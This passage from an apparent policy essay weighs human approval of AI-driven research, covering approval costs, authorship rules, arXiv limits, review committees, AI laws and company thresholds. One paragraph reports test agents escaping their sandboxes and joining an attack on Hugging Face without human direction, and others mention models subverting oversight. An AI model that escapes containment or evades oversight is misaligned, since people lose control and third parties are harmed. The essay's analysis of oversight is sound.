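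Feedback may help people learn when to trust a system. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. When people got both feedback and an explanation of the AI's advice, teams tended to beat the better of the person or the AI alone (g = 0.30, though the interval includes zero). When people got explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31). The studies also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that feedback caused the gain.

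Most of these experiments used AI systems much weaker than today's. Current models are probably better than people at more of the tasks, so there is less reason to have a person confirm technical answers. But the experiments didn't cover whether a study was worth its risks or whether a correct method was too dangerous to publish, and better technical accuracy wouldn't give a model the authority to decide either.

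### What an approval is worth

Suppose a planned experiment has a 1 percent chance of containing an error that would cost \$10 million. The expected loss is \$100,000. A reviewer who catches 30 percent of such errors would save \$30,000 on average, before subtracting the cost of the review.

net value = (chance of error × loss × share caught) − review − delay − wrong refusals

Three days of review at \$150 an hour would cost \$3,600. If each day of delay costs the project \$2,000, that adds \$6,000. The reviewer will also reject some sound plans. If the reviewer rejects 5 percent of them and each rejection wastes \$200,000 of useful work, the average cost is 0.99 × 0.05 × \$200,000, or \$9,900. After these costs, the check is worth \$10,500. It would be worth nothing if the reviewer rejected just over 10 percent of sound plans.

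The table changes one or two of the assumptions at a time and again leaves out the costs of the check.

| Situation | Expected loss | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | \$100,000 | \$30,000 |
| A more skilled reviewer catches 60 percent | \$100,000 | \$60,000 |
| An automated check has already removed 80 percent of errors | \$20,000 | \$6,000 |
| Nine in ten errors would come to light in time to undo the damage | \$10,000 | \$3,000 |
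| A routine run, in which an error would cost \$10,000 | \$100 | \$30 |
| A 1 in 10,000 chance of a \$1 billion loss | \$100,000 | \$30,000 |

For the routine run, the human check is worth just 12 minutes of the reviewer's time. Automated checks should usually come first, because once they have run, a human check for errors can cost more than it saves, even when a lot of money is at stake. In the third row, the human check would cost far more than the \$6,000 it saves. It would save even less if the reviewer tended to miss the same errors as the automated check.

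The 30 percent is also unlikely to stay constant. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. A laboratory that requires approval for minor decisions could therefore make its reviewers less careful about major ones.

This kind of calculation works best for ordinary losses that happen often enough to estimate. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a new AI model will cause a disaster, and a laboratory that caused an epidemic couldn't make up for it with savings elsewhere. The formula also covers only errors, so it leaves out the value of stopping a correct but dangerous result. To stop one, the reviewer needs to recognize danger as well as mistakes.

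### Where to require a stop

It makes sense to require a person's approval when a decision is high-stakes, the person can still prevent the harm, and they add something that other checks don't. For example, they might catch different errors or be needed to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The work should then stop until the person approves, rather than continue unless someone objects.

A person should approve the plan for a hazardous biological experiment before the laboratory releases the materials. A new treatment should need a person's approval before the first patient receives it, and again before any large increase in the dose or the number of patients. A person should also decide whether to share a dangerous method before anyone outside the project can see it, because withdrawing the paper later won't remove the copies.

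A person should have to approve the development of a more capable AI model at least twice: before the main training run, and before anyone uses the model, including inside the company. The people deciding on use will have test results that didn't exist when training began. Chan and colleagues note that companies already have approval procedures for major decisions such as training runs, and suggest using them to record how much AI influenced each decision. A person who chooses among options that an agent selected may have less control over the decision than their approval implies.

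Most other research doesn't need a person's approval at every stage. A person can set the goal and a spending limit, let the agents work, and check a sample of the results. Someone should still watch for signs of trouble and have a reliable way to halt the run. People should also examine a theorem or simulation more closely before relying on it to design a bridge or a drug.

The approver needs enough time to look for problems missing from the agent's summary. A laboratory can protect that time by limiting how many decisions one person handles a day. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating approvers, training them to recognize fatigue and building deliberate pauses into the software. These ideas draw on research into attention and automation, but laboratories would need to test whether they improve decisions about research.

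A competent approver knows the subject, since in the coding experiment programming skill helped and familiarity with agents didn't. A hazardous experiment may need two approvers, one who knows the science and one who knows the safety risks. Approvers should do some research without agents to keep their skills, and they should learn how their past decisions turned out. Real outcomes can take years, so a laboratory could add plans with deliberate errors to the queue and later tell approvers which errors they missed. This would also show whether its approvers catch 30 percent of serious errors or 3 percent.

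Approvers need to see the purpose of the whole project, the agent's assumptions, the failed runs, the worst plausible outcome and the original files. Writing down the main risks before reading the agent's recommendation may help, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. An explanation from the agent is not enough by itself. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing doctors a model's reasoning didn't protect them from its misleading answers.

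Finally, the approver must be able to say no. That is difficult for someone whose bonus depends on the project finishing on time, or whose manager can ask another person to sign instead. A refusal should stop the work until the team has dealt with the objection, and only someone independent of the project should be able to overrule it.

The list of mandatory stops should change as evidence comes in. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest moving a kind of result from human to agent review when audits show that agents judge it at least as well as people do, and moving it back if a later audit shows otherwise. Even then, they would leave some decisions to people because of the possible harm or the need for human understanding. An institution that reserves decisions for these reasons should say so openly, so that nobody takes the rule to mean that agents can't make them well.

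## Rules that keep people responsible

Most existing rules hold a person responsible for research but don't require anyone to approve it before it starts. Journals require human authors, but this rule applies only once the work is finished. Ethics and biosafety committees review plans in advance, though in the United States their authority often depends on who funds the research. AI laws mainly regulate the companies that build models, not the people who use them for research. An unattended system can therefore go from a question to a physical experiment without any rule requiring a person to read the plan.

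### Papers that nobody can sign

Medical journals have some of the most detailed authorship rules. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), sets four conditions. An author must have contributed substantially to the design of the work or to its data, drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all of it.

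An AI scientist could arguably meet the first two conditions, but it can't meet the last because nobody can hold it responsible for the paper's accuracy or integrity. ICMJE therefore tells journals not to accept AI systems as authors. Most publishers follow a similar position from the Committee on Publication Ethics, according to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on a computer science blog.

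The same conditions may also exclude the person who ran the system. Under the ICMJE rules, obtaining funding or generally supervising the group does not by itself qualify someone as an author. A user who types one sentence describing the scope and gets a paper back has contributed little to the design and nothing to the analysis. They could read the paper critically, approve it and accept responsibility for it, but that satisfies only three of the four conditions. A strict reading leaves such a paper with no eligible author. In practice, the user will probably claim that choosing the topic counts as design, and ICMJE leaves that judgment to the authors rather than the journal.

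Disclosure rules apply at submission. ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January, and *Use of AI by Authors* tells journals to require a description of any AI use in both the cover letter and the paper. Authors should report help with writing in the acknowledgments and help with data, analysis or figures in the methods section. The main objection to these rules is that journals mostly trust authors to follow them.

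More authors are disclosing AI use, at least in mathematics. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share of math preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. Only 6 percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the increase may come from authors who were already using AI and have started to disclose it.

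Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should urgently require detailed disclosures of AI use. The disclosure in his own essay names the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists what he used it for, including checking facts and finding words he could recall only by their definitions. For an unattended system, a list of tasks would be less useful, since the system did all of them. Readers would learn more from the claim-by-claim labels that Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest.

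### Credit for machine-made proofs

Mathematicians and AI companies disagree about who should get credit for a proof that a machine found. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses and more than 2,600 people have signed, reserves credit and responsibility for humans. Under it, human authors alone answer for a paper's correctness and citations. The declaration is a statement of principles, so nobody enforces it.

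OpenAI separates credit from responsibility. In August 2026 it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with a statement on attribution, which the blog post *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes. OpenAI takes responsibility for the proofs being correct, but says that claiming human authorship would misrepresent how an AI system produced them. One of the declaration's authors objected that this lets the company take "all responsibility and no credit", and considered it a clever political move.

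According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026), OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. OpenAI's paper on a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős, for instance, names only the company. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI defended this, saying the whole company had contributed, so it would be wrong to single out the people who prompted the model and checked the proof.

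The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major computer science publisher, allows neither practice. It requires every author to be an identifiable human and does not allow collective authorship, so OpenAI would have to name people to publish there. ICMJE permits a group name, but only if the paper identifies the members who take responsibility.

Readers of *Quick clarification on authorship* proposed two ways to assign authorship when AI contributes to a paper. One would give credit to whoever takes the blame, because holding software accountable changes nothing. The other would let an AI system be a co-author while the human authors take responsibility for its part. The second would describe the work more accurately, but a statement of who did what could do that without changing what authorship means.

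Authorship rules also can't establish where an idea came from. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working with AI agents on problems close to the Navier–Stokes result that OpenAI announced in September. As Gusev and Bernal Neira recount, Buckmaster says OpenAI's run began after word of their progress reached the company. OpenAI says it investigated and ruled out any influence from the prompts he gave its coding agent. Outsiders would need the company's records to judge, and no journal's disclosure form requires them.

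Mathematicians usually cite the results they use directly, but not the earlier results behind those. *The Leiden Declaration*, a blog post about the declaration, points out that human work will become harder to see as chains of machine-made proofs grow longer, and that none of the declaration's recommendations prevents this.

### Two papers a month

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, began limiting submissions on 1 October 2026. Each submitter may post at most two new papers a month and have at most three under consideration at once. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the limits a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI tools.

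Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363. That month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, or more than one for every five papers.

Submissions kept rising after the cap, reaching a record 42,152 in October, about 4 percent more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the policy, since submissions might have risen further without it. But a limit on each person does not prevent growth that comes from more people each submitting one or two papers.

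The limit does make it harder for one person to post a machine's entire output. One person would need 83 months to post the 166 FARS papers. But the blogger telescoper (2026) notes that the limit applies only to the submitter, so co-authors can take turns submitting. Ten people could post all 166 in nine months.

Avasthi (2026) raises the main objection, arguing that the cap lets moderators' available time determine how much science enters the record. A researcher whose agents produce a good result every week now has to hold most of those results back, and rejected submissions count towards the limit. She is right that a cap treats good and bad papers alike, but it may still be reasonable for a few months if moderators would otherwise fall so far behind that everyone had to wait.

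Cole (2026) reported in May that, under a second rule, arXiv would ban authors for a year if they submitted obviously AI-generated material that they had not checked. According to CERN Courier, some authors must then get work, typically three papers, through peer review before they can post freely again. arXiv typically holds co-authors jointly responsible. The rule gives the person who submits a machine's paper a reason to read it first. Critics quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv's staff could enforce it on so many papers.

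### Committees that review experiments

Unlike publication rules, review committees can stop an experiment before it begins. Whether a committee must review the plan depends on the experiment, the institution and the funder. The table lists the main U.S. rules.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who must approve or sign | Would it cover a privately funded agent's order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Rule on research with people | Federal funding, or an institution's own commitment | An ethics committee, unless the study is exempt | Usually not |
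| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules on clinical trials | Testing a regulated drug or device on people | An ethics committee and a named investigator | Yes |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on engineered DNA | NIH funding for such research at the institution that runs or sponsors it | A biosafety committee, for riskier experiments | Only if the customer or the laboratory has that funding |
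| Select agent regulations | Possessing or using a listed pathogen or toxin | A registered laboratory with approved staff | Yes, through the laboratory |
| Dual-use research policy of 2024 | Federal funding for certain high-risk biology | The lead scientist, the institution and, for some work, the funder | Usually not |

Ethics committees, called institutional review boards in the United States, weigh a study's risks to its participants and check that people can give informed consent. Under the Common Rule, the government can restrict or withdraw its approval of an institution that breaks the rules. This does little to deter a company that takes no federal money. If the company's AI agent recruits volunteers for an online psychology experiment, federal law may not require any committee to review the study.

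The FDA's rules are harder to avoid because they apply to drug trials regardless of who pays for them. An identifiable person, not an AI system, has to take charge of each trial as the investigator, and the FDA can disqualify that person for serious violations.

A university with NIH funding for work on engineered DNA has to apply the NIH guidelines to all such work that it conducts or sponsors, including work it sends to a private laboratory. The guidelines require approval in advance for some experiments and only notice to the committee for others, and they exempt many low-risk ones. The main penalty for breaking them is the loss of NIH funding, so a start-up and a contract laboratory that both lack such funding can choose whether to follow them.

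The select agent regulations are the strictest of the five. They cover anthrax, Ebola and several dozen other pathogens and toxins. A laboratory has to register with the government before it can hold them, name an official responsible for compliance, and submit its staff to a federal security check. Violations can be crimes. An AI agent can write a protocol for Ebola, but it can't legally obtain the virus. The rules work from a list, so a system that designs new biological material could come up with something dangerous that isn't on it.

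Dual-use policy covers research that could help people but could also cause serious harm, such as experiments that make a virus spread more easily. The United States adopted a unified policy in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to plan controls on dangerous research that has no federal funding. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. The requirements have been changing, so an institution planning such work has to confirm with its funder which ones apply. The 2024 policy relied on the lead scientist to notice that a project might fall under it, and a project that an AI runs unattended may have no lead scientist.

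European rules on genetically modified microorganisms depend less on funding. A 2009 EU directive requires whoever is responsible for using such organisms in a contained laboratory to assess the risks and to notify the authorities before first using the premises for this work. The directive covers a private laboratory that takes orders from AI agents, but the duty falls on the laboratory rather than on whoever designed the experiment.

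### AI laws and research agents

AI laws could fill some of these gaps, but those passed so far were written mainly for other purposes. The table also includes company policies and two proposals because they are the only texts listed that deal directly with automated AI research or a model's obedience to people.

| Rule | Main duty | Who enforces it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them | National authorities | It leaves out most research systems |
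| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | The state attorney general | Developers largely set their own standards |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | State authorities | Companies have to follow different rules in different states |
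| Company safety frameworks | Add safeguards or stop when a model reaches a set capability | The company | The company can rewrite them |
| Microsoft's draft code of conduct | Models must accept shutdown | Microsoft | Training may not make a model obey |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (a bill) | Stop building superintelligent AI and its "precursors" | Nobody yet, because it is not law | It may cover existing AI |

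Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a general duty of human oversight. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, ignore its output and stop it. This puts them on the loop. The Act puts people in the loop only when a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other physical trait. At least two people normally have to confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

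Most AI scientists fall outside Article 14, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education and policing but not planning experiments. A system that controls safety functions on laboratory machinery might count as high-risk. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products such as machinery, because the technical standards were not ready.

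The Act also exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. A custom-built AI scientist could qualify, but a general-purpose model sold to the public does not become exempt because a customer uses it for research. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess serious risks from those models, including misuse. This requirement covers the models inside many AI scientists, but it does not require anyone to approve what a particular user does with them.

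California's SB 53 takes a similar approach. It places its heaviest duties on companies that train very large models and have more than \$500 million in annual revenue. Their frameworks must address the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The attorney general can seek up to \$1 million for a violation. A university that builds an AI scientist on a commercial model has no duties under these provisions.

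An incident from July 2026 suggests another limit. OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal security test had escaped their isolated environments and reached the internet. Independent investigators found that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". SB 53 might not require a company to report an attack that only affected computers, because it mostly defines critical incidents by deaths, injuries or a raised risk of catastrophe.

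New York's RAISE Act also applies to frontier developers with more than \$500 million in revenue, and fines for a first violation reach \$1 million, according to The Paypers (November 2026). The act's shorter deadline would help only if the company recognizes the incident in time. Neither state law sets a minimum amount of human involvement in research.

Chan and colleagues suggest measuring that involvement before deciding whether to require it. They propose that AI companies confidentially report to governments how they use AI in high-stakes decisions, how they divide their computing power, and how often AI systems subvert controls. The aim is to estimate the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Companies might be reluctant to reveal figures that would help competitors.

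### Company thresholds and a proposed ban

The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies include thresholds for automated AI research. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the "Critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, AI progress is fast enough to do in four weeks what took about 20 in 2024. OpenAI commits to stop development at the Critical level until it has defined adequate safeguards.

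Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sets a threshold at a model that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one at a model that can replace an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026 and loosened its earlier commitment to pause, which shows how easily a company can change a rule it enforces on itself. SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks and explain significant changes.

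These thresholds are also difficult to measure. A model could be much better than an entry-level researcher at coding but worse at choosing experiments. People inside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, even though crossing it may delay a product.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct applies to the models themselves. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, so a model must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. An AI scientist following it would stop if it could not get permission for an experiment. Training a model to follow this rule when unmonitored is much harder than writing it down. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

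The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would go furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Reason magazine's main objection to the original bill is that it would criminalize AI that people already use. A narrower ban would have to define when AI's help counts as self-improvement. AI already writes most of the code at leading companies, so a definition could easily cover ordinary work or miss the research that the ban is meant to stop.

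### One experiment sent to an outside laboratory

Suppose a California start-up with no federal funding runs an unattended system that studies heat-resistant enzymes. The system designs a new gene, plans to insert it into a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria, orders the DNA, and sends the protocol to a contract laboratory that also has no federal funding.

| Step | Who must sign | Why |
|---|---|---|
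| The system writes the plan | Nobody | No rule covers a private plan for low-risk research |
| The company opens accounts with the DNA supplier and the laboratory | Someone with authority to bind the company | The suppliers' contracts |
| The system orders the DNA | Nobody at the company, unless the supplier asks | Many suppliers voluntarily screen both the customer and the sequence |
| The system sends the protocol | Nobody, if the account allows automated orders | The order can bind the company anyway |
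| The laboratory accepts the work | Whoever the laboratory's own procedures name | Workplace safety law and the laboratory's policies |
| The company submits a paper | At least one human author | Journal and preprint rules |

The fourth step rests on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which California and nearly every other state have adopted. Under the Act, automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. So the start-up would probably have to pay for the experiment, and could be liable for harm it caused, even though nobody there had seen the plan. The person who opened the account may have done so months earlier, for a different project.

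Small changes to the project bring in more people.

| Change | Who else must sign |
|---|---|
| A university with NIH funding for engineered DNA sponsors the work | Its biosafety committee, if the experiment is not exempt or subject only to notice |
| The experiment uses a listed pathogen | The official responsible for a registered laboratory, and only approved staff may handle the pathogen |
| The company tests the enzyme as a drug in volunteers | An ethics committee, the investigator and each volunteer, after the FDA has had a chance to object |
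| Federal money pays for high-risk dual-use work | The lead scientist and the institution, and possibly the funding agency, under whichever policy then applies |

The people who sign have different responsibilities, so it may be that none of them reviews the whole project. The DNA supplier sees a sequence, the laboratory a protocol, and the journal a paper.

Contract laboratories are probably the easiest place to add a check, since every physical experiment has to pass through one. They could require a named scientist from the customer's organization to approve each new type of experiment and state the purpose of the project, while letting agents repeat approved protocols with small changes. A law could make this a condition of operating, whoever pays for the work. Without such a law, laboratories that require this approval may lose customers to those that don't.
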